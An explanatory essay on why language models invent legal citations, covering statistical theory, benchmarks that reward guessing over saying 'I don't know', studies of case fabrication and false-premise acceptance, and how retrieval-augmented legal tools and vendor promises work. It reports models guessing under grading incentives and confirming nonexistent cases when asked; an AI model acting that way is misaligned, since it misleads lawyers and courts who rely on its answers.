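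The argument starts from an old statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose that a fifth of the documents in a large sample each contain a fact that appears nowhere else in the sample. The estimate is that roughly a fifth of future documents will contain a fact that is not in the sample at all. To match real text, a calibrated model trained on the sample has to devote at least about a fifth of its output to statements that are not in the sample. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are far more false ones.

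The simplest version of the result holds with at least 99 percent probability over the choice of training data:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007, and the term before it is tiny if there are enough falsehoods. That leaves the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration.

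Kalai and Vempala see no statistical necessity for a language model to invent references to publications. Authors, libraries and indexes all repeat the details of a book or article, so few references appear only once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models that get them wrong may lack the capacity to store them all. Famous court decisions are like books in this respect, since thousands of later opinions repeat their names and numbers. A routine trial court order is probably more like the one-off facts for which they do see a statistical necessity for errors, because its Westlaw number may appear only once in the public text that developers collect, or not at all.

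The theorem has other limits. *Innovation* (2026), which restates and extends it, points out that one version of the bound is uninformative once the training collection is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. Avoiding this requires also assuming that the unseen statements are all equally likely on average. The theorem also describes models straight after pretraining. Post-training, which then turns the text predictor into a chatbot, can reduce both hallucination and calibration. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterward.

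In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They compared writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model can be used as a judge by counting the statements to which it assigns a high probability as valid. They show that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate as a judge on a test that is half valid statements and half random errors. When a fact follows no pattern and never appeared in training, the judge can only guess. Its error rate is then one half, and the corresponding rate of false output is close to 100 percent.

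This still doesn't make invention inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. A chatbot could also decline when asked for an obscure citation. In their second argument, Kalai and colleagues try to explain why chatbots so often don't decline.

### Grading that rewards guessing

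Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model scores higher on average by answering whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, a model with a 5 percent chance of getting a page number right earns an average of 0.05 points by answering and zero by abstaining.

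Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold t in the instructions. The average score for answering is then

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1−t) is greater than (1−p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −pt leaves p > t, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

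| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 30% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which looks like a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score that response below a passable answer with invented details.

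The arithmetic is correct, but it is less certain that it explains how real chatbots behave, because Kalai and colleagues did not test whether changing the grading reduces guessing. Developers also have other reasons to prefer a chatbot that answers, such as customers who dislike being turned away. Still, the argument identifies a mismatch that matters for lawyers. Most benchmarks set the confidence threshold for answering at zero, but the threshold for giving a legal citation should be very high. Leaving out a citation makes a brief slightly weaker, while a lawyer who includes an invented one may have to pay thousands of dollars or lose their license.

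### Questions about random cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurements in *Large Legal Fictions*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all from 2023, so the results are now dated. They drew 5,000 random cases from each of three levels of federal court and wrote 14 kinds of question, ranging from whether a case is real to what its central holding was. They checked the replies to nine of these against known answers. For the other five, they asked the same question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions, since contradictory replies can't both be true. This method gives only a minimum error rate, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

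For questions with recorded answers, the share of false responses ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. GPT-4 had the following results on some individual questions when the prompt included a few sample answers.

| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | Trial courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided this case? | 0% false | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
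| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Name a case that it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |

The top row fits the account of form and content almost perfectly. The prompt included the citation, and the reporter's abbreviation shows the level of court. Only one court's decisions appear in the *U.S. Reports*, so a model that has learned the pattern will always name the right court. The *Federal Reporter* covers 13 courts and the *Federal Supplement* 94, so for those the model has to remember the particular case. Models also made fewer errors on more prominent Supreme Court cases, and for three of the four models errors fell steeply among the most prominent tenth. When models got the author of an opinion wrong, they tended to name the same few justices. Llama 2 named Justice Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice John McLean.

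The second row shows the opposite pattern, and the scoring may be part of the reason. Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as not hallucinating. They say that refusals were rare, but some of their figures are hard to explain without many refusals. When asked for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, GPT-3.5 had a false rate of zero without sample answers in the prompt and 100 percent with them. It probably declined every time until the samples showed it what an answer looked like, since it is unlikely to have quoted 5,000 opinions correctly and then none.

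The 58 percent figure applies to cases picked at random from two centuries of reports, most of which no lawyer would ask about. It describes fairly well what happens when someone asks a 2023 model about a particular obscure decision, but it doesn't mean that more than half of what a chatbot says about law is false, though it is often repeated as if it did.

Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises, such as questions about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, or about the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision that it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the invented dissent in 69 percent of Supreme Court cases and 84 percent of appeals court cases, and gave a year for the invented overruling 53 percent of the time. PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise. Llama 2 accepted almost none, but mostly because it rejected premises whether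 they were true or false, and it often denied that a real judge or case existed.

The lawyer in *Mata* was in a similar position, as is anyone researching a losing argument. A law librarian might have told him that the cases he wanted didn't exist.

### Drafting whole documents

People who get in trouble with a judge over invented citations have usually asked a chatbot to draft something, which leaves the model to choose the cases. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of request. They took real filings in which courts had found invented citations and wrote prompts that could have produced them, each with the facts of the dispute and a request for relevant cases. They gave the 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each the default for free users at some point. The drafts contained more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw.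 Their description of the experiment doesn't mention a search tool, so the models probably answered without one.

The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25 percent of their citations. The rate dropped to 1.23 percent with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Liu and colleagues calculate that a gap this large between GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o model would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.001).

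These rates are far below those that Dahl and colleagues found, mainly because a model that chooses its own cases can choose famous ones. Half of the GPT-3.5 models' citations were to cases that other courts had cited more than 500 times, yet these models had the highest error rate. One of the GPT-4o models chose much less famous cases, with a median of 105 citations per case, although models of that generation had the lowest error rates. Obscure cases are harder for any given model, but differences between models evidently depend on other things too. Liu and colleagues don't establish why the rate went back up.

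A filing usually cites many cases, and one invented case is enough to get its author into trouble. If each citation independently has the same chance r of being fabricated, the chance that at least one of 20 is fabricated is 1 − (1 − r)^20. This is about 22 percent when r is 1.23 percent, and about 74 percent when r is 6.57 percent. Real errors probably aren't independent, since a draft on an obscure subject is likely to contain several and one on a familiar subject none. At the same average rate, this clustering means that fewer drafts contain a fabricated citation, but those that do contain more of them. Even so, a lawyer who keeps filing such drafts without checking them will eventually cite an invented case.

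Newer models also cite more cases per document, which can partly offset a lower fabrication rate. The count leaves out misgrounded citations.

### Recovering a court's own citations

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) is a harder test, with nearly 24,000 questions based on 1,000 American court opinions from the past decade. In the main task, a model reads a lawyer's description of a client's problem, based on one of the opinions, and must list the cases the court cited. In a second task, it receives some of those citations and must supply the rest. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list with the share of the court's list that the model found.

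None of the 21 models reached 7 out of 100 on either task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on both, with 6.80 and 6.35. Size helped only a little. Llama-3.1-70B scored 3.82 on the main task, while a version about a ninth its size scored 1.47. SaulLM-54B, which had extra training on legal text, scored 3.77.

These scores are very low, but a model can miss in this test without inventing anything, because it may have named a real and relevant case that the court happened not to cite. In one published example, a New Hampshire lawyer asks for cases to argue that mere possession of a drug doesn't prove an intent to sell it. The list of missing citations includes 135 S. Ct. 1609, *Rodriguez v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision on how long the police may prolong a traffic stop. The question doesn't mention a traffic stop, so even an excellent lawyer would have missed this case. A model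 that named *Rodriguez* might still get no credit if it used the official citation, 575 U.S. 348, because the scoring compares the citation strings.

Chen and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of the unmatched citations into nonexistent cases, garbled references to real ones, real but irrelevant cases, and real cases that might be relevant. The audit was qualitative, so it didn't measure how many of the unmatched citations were to nonexistent cases.

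They also define a Misleading Answer Rate, which covers these two tasks and a third, in which the model has to identify the opinion behind an anonymized set of facts:

Misleading Answer Rate = (responses that score 40 or less and name a specific case or citation) ÷ (all responses that score 40 or less)

The rate was above 94 percent for 20 of the 21 models and 89 percent for the other, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Despite its name, the rate mostly reflects how seldom a model declines to answer, rather than how often it fabricates cases, because almost every answer on the first two tasks scores below 40. An answer listing five real, relevant cases would count as misleading if none of them were on the court's list. The rate does show that these models gave an answer nearly every time, as one would expect if developers had rewarded them for guessing.

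### Telling the model not to guess

An obvious remedy is to ask the chatbot not to make anything up. Chen and colleagues tried this with three fairly small open models, adding an instruction not to guess unless certain of the exact citation, and otherwise to reply that the model could not verify it.

| Model | Misleading Answer Rate, original prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
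| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 62.7% |

Two of the models declined noticeably more often, and the third almost ignored the instruction. None became better at finding the right citations, and their scores stayed near zero, which is unsurprising because an instruction adds no information about which cases exist. The instruction still has some value, since "I cannot verify this" is much better for a lawyer than a false citation. But even the most responsive model still named cases in more than 60 percent of its answers. Because the models gave almost no right answers, the test results are not enough to tell whether they declined when they were most likely to be wrong or more or less at random.

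There is little reason to rely on older models to follow an instruction to answer only if they know the answer. Kalai and colleagues gave that instruction to DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in 2025, when they asked it for Kalai's birthday. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Larger and newer models may well follow such an instruction better.

### Asking the chatbot to confirm

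Many people who receive a suspicious citation ask the same chatbot whether the case is real, as the *Mata* lawyer eventually did. A "yes" is weak evidence because it comes from the same training as the citation, and the chatbot has not checked any source since. The model also bases its answer on the earlier conversation, which already presents the case as real.

Dahl and colleagues found that models tended to say "yes" when asked whether any case existed. Their main test used only real cases, so this tendency made the models look accurate. GPT-3.5 was wrong less than half a percent of the time without sample answers. The researchers revealed the weakness by asking about fake cases. In a hypothetical example, if a chatbot says "yes" to 95 percent of real cases and 90 percent of invented ones, a "yes" should raise someone's estimate that a case is real from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

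A model's "no" when asked whether a case exists isn't reliable either. In the same test, GPT-4 answered "no" for about a fifth of the real Supreme Court cases, and Llama 2, when given sample answers, did so for every real case.

Chen and colleagues write that models find it easier to verify a citation than to produce one, because they scored far higher on the verification tasks. On the error-spotting task, most of that difference comes from the grading. A model got two points out of five for flagging a correct citation as wrong, or for flagging a wrong one without supplying the right one. A program that called every citation wrong and corrected none would score 40 out of 100, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. If half the citations were correct, a program that approved everything would score 60. Only SaulLM-54B beat that, with 76. Scores were higher on a task about whether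 a case was the right authority for a point, but in the published example the paragraph names the correct case, so a reader needs no legal knowledge to see that another case was substituted.

Asking again in a fresh conversation is somewhat more useful. A model's answers tend to agree when it has learned a fact well, but invented details often vary, as DeepSeek's three birthdays did. If a chatbot gives two different page numbers for the same volume of the same reporter, at least one is wrong. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that a citation is right. Dahl and colleagues measured confidence by drawing ten more answers to each question and counting how many matched the original. All four models were overconfident by this measure. GPT-4 was the most accurate, but it was worse calibrated than GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, so its consistency overstated its accuracy by more.

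### Newer models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 models. The experiment by Liu and colleagues stops at GPT-5.1, and the newest OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested was GPT-5 mini. More recent evidence on guessing in general comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics from Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models. The firm introduced it because it shared Kalai and colleagues' worry about grading, and the main score penalizes wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guessed instead of declining when it did not answer correctly.

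In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that rate as 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In November, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Gemini 4 Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, based on benchmark results.

The drop from 92 to 51 percent suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing, which fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that guessing depends on how developers train and test a model. GPT-6 Astra still guessed on about half of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The questions in this test also didn't ask for case citations, and a model that declines to guess about history may still guess when a user demands precedents.

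A low hallucination rate doesn't show how much a model knows, which the benchmark measures separately as accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest hallucination rate was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declines to answer nearly every question. A chatbot like that would not have invented cases for the lawyers in *Mata*, but it would not have helped them find real ones.

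## How retrieval grounding works, and the argument that it should help

A lawyer looking for authority needs real cases, and a chatbot that has only learned to decline to answer provides none. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) should supply them by fetching real texts for the model to write from.

The question in *Mata* was whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the Montreal Convention's two-year limit on lawsuits. It is a good example because courts have given different answers.

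### What the courts have held

In December 2009 an American Airlines jet ran off the end of a runway in Kingston, Jamaica. The airline filed for bankruptcy in November 2011, about three weeks before the two-year deadline to sue over the accident. George Ireland, a passenger, sued a year later. In *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (Ross, 2014), a federal judge in New York had to decide whether the bankruptcy had extended his deadline. Ireland relied on section 108(c) of the Bankruptcy Code, which keeps some deadlines open until 30 days after notice that the automatic halt on lawsuits (the stay) has ended.

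A real case, *New Pentax Film v. Trans World Airlines* (1996), supported Ireland's position. In it, a judge in the court that later heard *Mata* held that section 108(c) of the Bankruptcy Code extended an identical time limit in the Warsaw Convention, the treaty that preceded Montreal. When a treaty and a federal statute conflict, the later one prevails, and the Bankruptcy Code came after the Warsaw Convention.

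Ross did not follow that decision. The Montreal Convention took effect in 2003, after the Code, so the same reasoning now favored the treaty. She was also bound by *Fishman v. Delta Air Lines* (1998), in which the Second Circuit had held that a plaintiff must sue within two years to have a claim at all, and that the period runs even while the plaintiff is a child. She dismissed Ireland's suit.

The answer is less certain elsewhere. In *Husmann v. Trans World Airlines* (1999), the Eighth Circuit, which covers Missouri and nearby states, assumed that section 108(c) would give a plaintiff the extra 30 days. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina assumed the same in *Okeke v. Northwest Airlines, Inc.* (2010). Ross found neither decision persuasive because neither court had seriously considered the question. A good answer for a lawyer in a New York federal court is therefore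 "no", with a mention of the contrary decisions.

### Preparing the texts

Before anyone asks a question, the operator collects opinions, statutes and regulations, and stores each with a record of its name, citation, court and date. Collections differ a lot. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, launched in November 2023, searched cases, statutes and regulations, and the notes Westlaw's editors attach to them. Another Thomson Reuters product from the same period, Ask Practical Law AI, searched only the company's own library of about 90,000 practical guides and similar resources, according to Magesh and colleagues.

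The software then splits each document into passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. At that length, Ross's 12-page opinion would become roughly 35 passages. Ross describes the *New Pentax* ruling in one paragraph and explains in the next why she won't follow it. If the software cuts between the two, the passage before the cut presents the rule with no sign that she rejected it. Designers can reduce this risk with longer or overlapping passages.

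Next, the software builds indexes. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word, like the index of a book. It is very good at finding exact strings such as "108(c)" or "Fishman". But a lawyer who types "pause" may miss Ross's opinion, because she writes "tolling", "suspended" and "extended".

Embeddings deal with this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two embeddings, the software multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is called the dot product, and a high one indicates similar texts. Lewis and colleagues used a network trained on trivia and search-engine questions paired with passages that contained the answers. Embeddings are worse than keywords at telling citations apart, since two citations that differ by one digit can have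 nearly the same embedding. Many systems therefore search with both and merge the results.

### From the question to an answer

When the lawyer submits the question, the software computes the question's embedding and looks for the passages whose embeddings are most similar. Comparing it with tens of millions of passages one by one would be slow, so most systems use approximate methods that examine only part of the index.

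The table shows how such a search might go. The texts are real, but the scores are invented.

| Text | Content | Similarity (invented) | Score after reranking (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ireland* (E.D.N.Y. 2014) | Bankruptcy does not extend the two years | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| *New Pentax* (S.D.N.Y. 1996) | Section 108(c) extends the same limit in the earlier treaty | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| *Husmann* (8th Cir. 1999) | Assumes that section 108(c) adds 30 days | 0.82 | 0.80 |
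| A Ninth Circuit opinion | Whether the two years apply to claims that arise later | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Montreal Convention, Article 35 | The two-year limit itself | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| *Fishman* (2d Cir. 1998) | The limit is a condition of suing, and childhood does not pause it | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Bankruptcy Code, section 108(c) | Some deadlines run until 30 days after notice that the stay has ended | 0.58 | 0.72 |

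The Ninth Circuit opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, has much of the same vocabulary but concerns a different question. A system that kept only the four most similar texts would include it and leave out *Fishman*, the one decision that binds New York's federal courts. Many systems therefore retrieve more passages than they need and rerank them. The initial search compares embeddings of the question and the passages that were computed separately. A reranker is a slower model that processes the question and a passage together and scores how well the passage answers the question. Lewis and colleagues got excellent results on trivia questions without a reranker, but such questions usually have a single short answer.

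The software can also filter by court and date, often before the search. Keeping only treaties, federal statutes and decisions from the federal courts that cover New York removes *Husmann* and the Ninth Circuit opinion, and leaves five texts. Filtering well takes legal knowledge. Keeping only decisions made after the Montreal Convention took effect in 2003 would remove *Fishman*, though that cutoff might seem sensible. Keeping only decisions from the trial court that heard *Mata* would remove both *Fishman* and *Ireland*, and leave *New Pentax*.

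The software then adds the remaining passages, each with a label, and the lawyer's question to the prompt. It usually tells the model to answer only from these passages, to give the label of the supporting passage after each statement, and to indicate if the passages don't settle the question.

The model still predicts one token after another, but its prompt now includes the retrieved text. In a closed-book answer, the digits in *Ireland v. AMR Corp.*, 20 F. Supp. 3d 341, have to come from training, where they may have appeared only a few times. When they are already in the prompt, the most probable continuation is to copy them. With retrieval, the model might answer that bankruptcy does not extend the two-year limit in New York's federal courts (*Ireland*), because the Second Circuit treats it as a condition of suing (*Fishman*), although an earlier decision under the old treaty went the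 other way (*New Pentax*). A closed-book model might also correctly answer "no", but give *Ireland* the wrong number or cite an invented case instead.

After the model has written its answer, the software turns the labels into links. It can take each case's name and number from the database record, so the model doesn't have to write them. The software can also look up any citation the model adds on its own and delete it if the case isn't in the database.

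The next step is a citator check, which *Fishman* passes easily. *Second Circuit's Recent Opinion Delivers Reminder* (Wallace, 2022) describes *Cohen v. American Airlines* (2021), in which the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal of a suit that a passenger filed nearly three years after a flight from France to Texas. A citator should show that Ross declined to follow *New Pentax*.

If even the best passages score poorly, the system should report that it found nothing suitable. LLRX's *The Truth About Hallucinations in Legal Research AI* (2023) contrasts the "0 results" message of a traditional legal database with chatbots that produce something plausible anyway. The cutoff score is hard to choose, because passages can score poorly on an unusual question even when a good source exists. In *Mata*, however, a working system asked for cases supporting the argument could have found *New Pentax*,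 which is real but weak authority.

Vendors have published little about how their systems carry out these steps. Serena Wellen, a product executive at LexisNexis, wrote in 2024 that every prompt to Lexis+ AI passed through at least "five crucial checkpoints".

### The original formula

Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, described RAG as a way to combine two kinds of memory. A language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned. The index holds text that the model can consult. Their basic formula gives the probability of an answer:

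p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x,z)

- x is the question, and y is a possible answer.
- z is a retrieved passage, and Σ means adding up the results for all the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues retrieved five or ten per question during training.
- p(z|x) is the weight that the search gives to passage z for this question. It is proportional to e raised to the power of the dot product, so a passage whose dot product is 0.69 higher gets about twice the weight.
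- p(y|x,z) is the probability that the model writes answer y when it has the question and that one passage.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the search weights *Ireland* at 0.6, *Fishman* at 0.3 and *New Pentax* at 0.1. Suppose also that the model would answer "no" with probability 0.95 if given only *Ireland*, 0.8 if given only *Fishman* and 0.1 if given only *New Pentax*. The overall probability of "no" is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

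For a longer answer, p(y|x,z) is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. This version, RAG-Sequence, treats the whole answer as coming from one passage at a time. A variant called RAG-Token adds up the passages' contributions separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several passages.

Lewis and colleagues trained the generator together with the network that encodes questions, without labeling which passages to retrieve. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, RAG-Sequence gave exactly the right answer 44.5 percent of the time. A model without retrieval scored 34.5 percent, even though it had 11 billion parameters and RAG's generator had 400 million. People also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, with one clue in each pair written using retrieval and the other without it. They judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7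 percent of pairs and the other clue more factual in 7.1 percent.

Most current products don't compute this sum. They put all the passages into one prompt and have the model write a single answer, so the relevant probability is p(y|x, z₁, …, zₖ), where z₁ to zₖ are the k passages. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAG more generally as adding relevant outside knowledge to the model's input. The search system and the language model also often come from different companies. LexisNexis, for example, launched its tool with models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

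For legal questions, putting the retrieved passages in a single prompt is an improvement. RAG-Sequence gives the generator *New Pentax* without *Ireland*, so the input doesn't show that a later judge found the reasoning out of date. A model that receives both can compare them. But a single prompt loses the explicit weights on each passage, and it is harder to tell which passage, if any, a sentence came from.

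Unlike with a closed-book model, the operator of either version can also add yesterday's decision to the index without retraining anything. Johnston argues in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, a 2025 article for a Harvard law journal, that the method suits law particularly well because good databases of cases, statutes and regulations already exist.

### The argument in six premises

The case for retrieval as a cure for false citations depends on six premises, which marketing rarely spells out:

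1. Models invent cases because they write without sources.
2. The database holds the cases that a lawyer might cite, and no invented ones.
3. The search finds the relevant ones.
4. The model cites only what the search retrieved.
5. The model's statements follow from the texts it cites.
6. Those texts are still good law.

If all six are true, every citation in the answer leads to a real case that supports the sentence before it. Each of the six contributes to this result in a different way.

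Whether a cited case exists depends only on premises 2 and 4. If every case in the database is real, and every citation comes from the database, then every citation is real, even if the search works badly. An answer that cited the Ninth Circuit's opinion on late claims as a ruling about bankruptcy would still be citing a real case.

Software can also enforce premise 4. A program extracts each citation from the draft, looks it up, compares the names, and rejects anything the database doesn't contain. This filter makes premise 1 unnecessary, because it keeps invented cases from reaching the reader regardless of why the model invents them.

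The filter has to search the list of decisions, not their full text. Castel's opinion in *Mata* is in the legal databases and discusses the invented *Varghese* case at length, so a simple text search for "Varghese" would return that opinion. The database also has to be nearly complete, or the filter will delete real citations. CourtListener's lookup service checks against more than 18 million citations, according to Hicks, and still misses some real ones.

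Checking that a citation is in the database is weaker than premise 4, because a model can recall a real case that the search did not retrieve, and the citation would pass the filter even though the model never had the opinion's text. In 2020, Lewis and colleagues saw their system combine memory with retrieved text. It correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. When it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, the retrieved passages influenced the first word of each book title, and the model appeared to complete the rest from memory. They counted the ability to answer without a matching passage as an advantage, which is fair for trivia, but in a legal tool it means that unsourced statements can appear among sourced ones. A stricter filter that accepts only citations to passages in the prompt guarantees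 that the model had the text, but not that it used it.

Support is harder to secure, because it also requires premises 3, 5 and 6.

No database records whether a search found the relevant cases. An answer that relied on *New Pentax* alone could quote it perfectly and still be wrong for a New York court today. A reader couldn't detect the problem from that opinion, because the Second Circuit decided *Fishman* two years later.

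Checking whether a statement follows from an opinion requires reading the opinion. A model might write that, according to *New Pentax*, bankruptcy tolls, or pauses, the two-year limit. The judge in that case wrote that section 108(c) does not toll the limit but extends it until 30 days after notice that the stay has ended. A lawyer who relied on the model's statement could wrongly believe that the client had months left. Checking the name, number and link with software would not reveal the mistake. Some products now use a second model to compare the sentence with the opinion, but that model may also be wrong.

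A citator enforces part of premise 6, since it can flag a decision that a higher court has reversed. It is less help with *New Pentax*. That decision's argument from the order of enactment failed because a new treaty replaced the one the decision interpreted, which happened without a court having to reverse the decision. A lawyer has to work out how much of the ruling survives.

Small weaknesses in these premises add up. If the search, the reading and the legal status were each right for 95 percent of statements, independently of one another, all three would be right for about 86 percent. These figures are also only an illustration. Every link could still lead to a real case, even where one of the three was wrong.

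### Four things sold as grounding

"Grounding" can refer to different arrangements. In the loosest, a general chatbot searches the open web. McConnell, in *Why your legal AI needs more than the open web*, points out that court opinions there are mixed with blog comments and outdated articles, and that free copies may not mark where the majority opinion ends and a dissent begins. The web also has no citator. McConnell works for Thomson Reuters, which sells the alternative, but these are real weaknesses in premise 2. Some web pages also repeat invented cases.

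The law firm Steptoe is more optimistic. A mid-2026 edition of its AI column argues that the best general models are capable legal researchers, because most statutes and reported decisions are free online and a model with web access can often find them. It recommends having the model fetch the full text of every source and then check each citation and quotation against it. The advice is sensible, but it makes the lawyer responsible for steps that a dedicated product is supposed to carry out automatically.

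The standard legal products instead search a database whose contents an editor or publisher has chosen, which satisfies most of premise 2 from the start. Searching such a database no longer requires an expensive subscription. Hicks describes a connector that lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener. A general chatbot with this connector is a legal RAG system, although it lacks a finished citator.

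A system can also write an answer first and attach citations afterward. The result can look the same on the screen, with a link after every sentence, but the argument for grounding no longer applies because the sources didn't shape the answer. Suppose a model writes from memory that bankruptcy extends the Montreal limit, and software then looks for a case to support that sentence. It may well find *New Pentax*. The link will be real and the passage will seem to fit, but *Ireland* and *Fishman* won't come up because the software searched only for support. The *Mata* lawyer made the same mistake when he asked for cases supporting a conclusion he had already chosen.

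Ashraf and Colbert (2026), in *The Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal Is Here*, promise authoritative content from the first step of their Thomson Reuters product's reasoning, "not retrieved afterward to check the answer".

An agent is a model that chooses which tools to use and in what order, and it can search repeatedly. On the bankruptcy question, it might first find *Ireland*, see that Ross relies on *Fishman*, open that opinion, and then check whether the Second Circuit has since changed its position, which would lead it to *Cohen*. That is close to how a good lawyer works. Using an agent mainly strengthens premise 3, because it can search again if the first search is poor. But it also reads more and draws more intermediate conclusions, any of which can be wrong.

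Thomson Reuters built the 2026 version of its assistant, CoCounsel Legal, as an agent. Ramanathan (2026), in *CoCounsel Legal*, describes a "citation ledger" that records every source the agent opens and the passages it reads. With a record like this, software can enforce the stricter version of premise 4 by rejecting any citation to a source the agent never opened.

Products increasingly combine these arrangements. Ramanathan, who runs the legal business at Thomson Reuters, writes that CoCounsel Legal "doesn't reason from the web", but in December 2025 LexisNexis (2025) announced a version of its Protégé assistant that draws on LexisNexis's legal content, the customer's documents and the open web. Calling such a product "grounded" means little unless the reader knows which source each sentence came from.

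### What the vendors have promised

The boldest promises, made in 2023 and 2024, appear in the LexisNexis announcement of Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, and statements that Magesh and colleagues collected.

| Company and date | Claim | Premises it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis, October 2023 | "hallucination-free linked legal citations" | 2 and 4: links lead only to real cases |
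| LexisNexis, October 2023 | "checks all citations against Shepard's" | Part of 6: the case's status |
| Casetext, 2023 | CoCounsel "does not make up facts", and answers from reliable sources "or not … at all" | 2, 4 and 5: real sources, and statements that follow from them |
| Thomson Reuters, 2023 | Checks "ensure our answers are grounded in good law" | 5 and 6: support and current status |
| Thomson Reuters, February 2024 | RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" | 2 and 4, or nearly all, depending on the definition |

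LexisNexis worded its promise carefully, but readers could easily miss its limits. LawSites (2023), a legal technology blog, correctly reported that the promise applied to linked citations, but its headline was about hallucination-free answers, which would be a very different product. The following year, Wellen wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and that it covered only linked citations. She advised users to check any citation without a link. Lexis+ AI could therefore still display a citation that it had not matched to a document. The filter for premise 4 labeled such citations by omitting the link, instead of deleting them, so a lawyer had to know what a missing link meant.

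Casetext, a startup that Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million in 2023, made the broadest claim, on the grounds that it had limited its CoCounsel tool to known databases. That limit supports a claim that the tool won't invent cases, but not that it won't invent facts, since a model can misstate an opinion it has been given.

Thomson Reuters also promised more than retrieval can guarantee, but the same article tells users that it is "still incredibly important to read the documents" to make sure they support the lawyer's position. The company would not need to add this if it had fully secured premise 5. Legal Current's *Legal Industry Reaction to AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw Precision*, the company's roundup of press coverage, repeats a journalist's report that Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw products, considered solving hallucinations "a pretty low bar to clear". That is about right if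 "hallucination" means an invented case. The "nearly zero" claim probably relies on the same definition, since one of the company's executives seemed to use the word narrowly.

Some later claims are more modest. By May 2025, LexisNexis (2025) wrote that Lexis+ AI "reduces" the risk of hallucination. Others still go too far. An undated Thomson Reuters article lists RAG among the features that "ensure that answers are only coming from validated materials". RAG puts validated materials in the prompt, but the model can still draw on what it learned in training.

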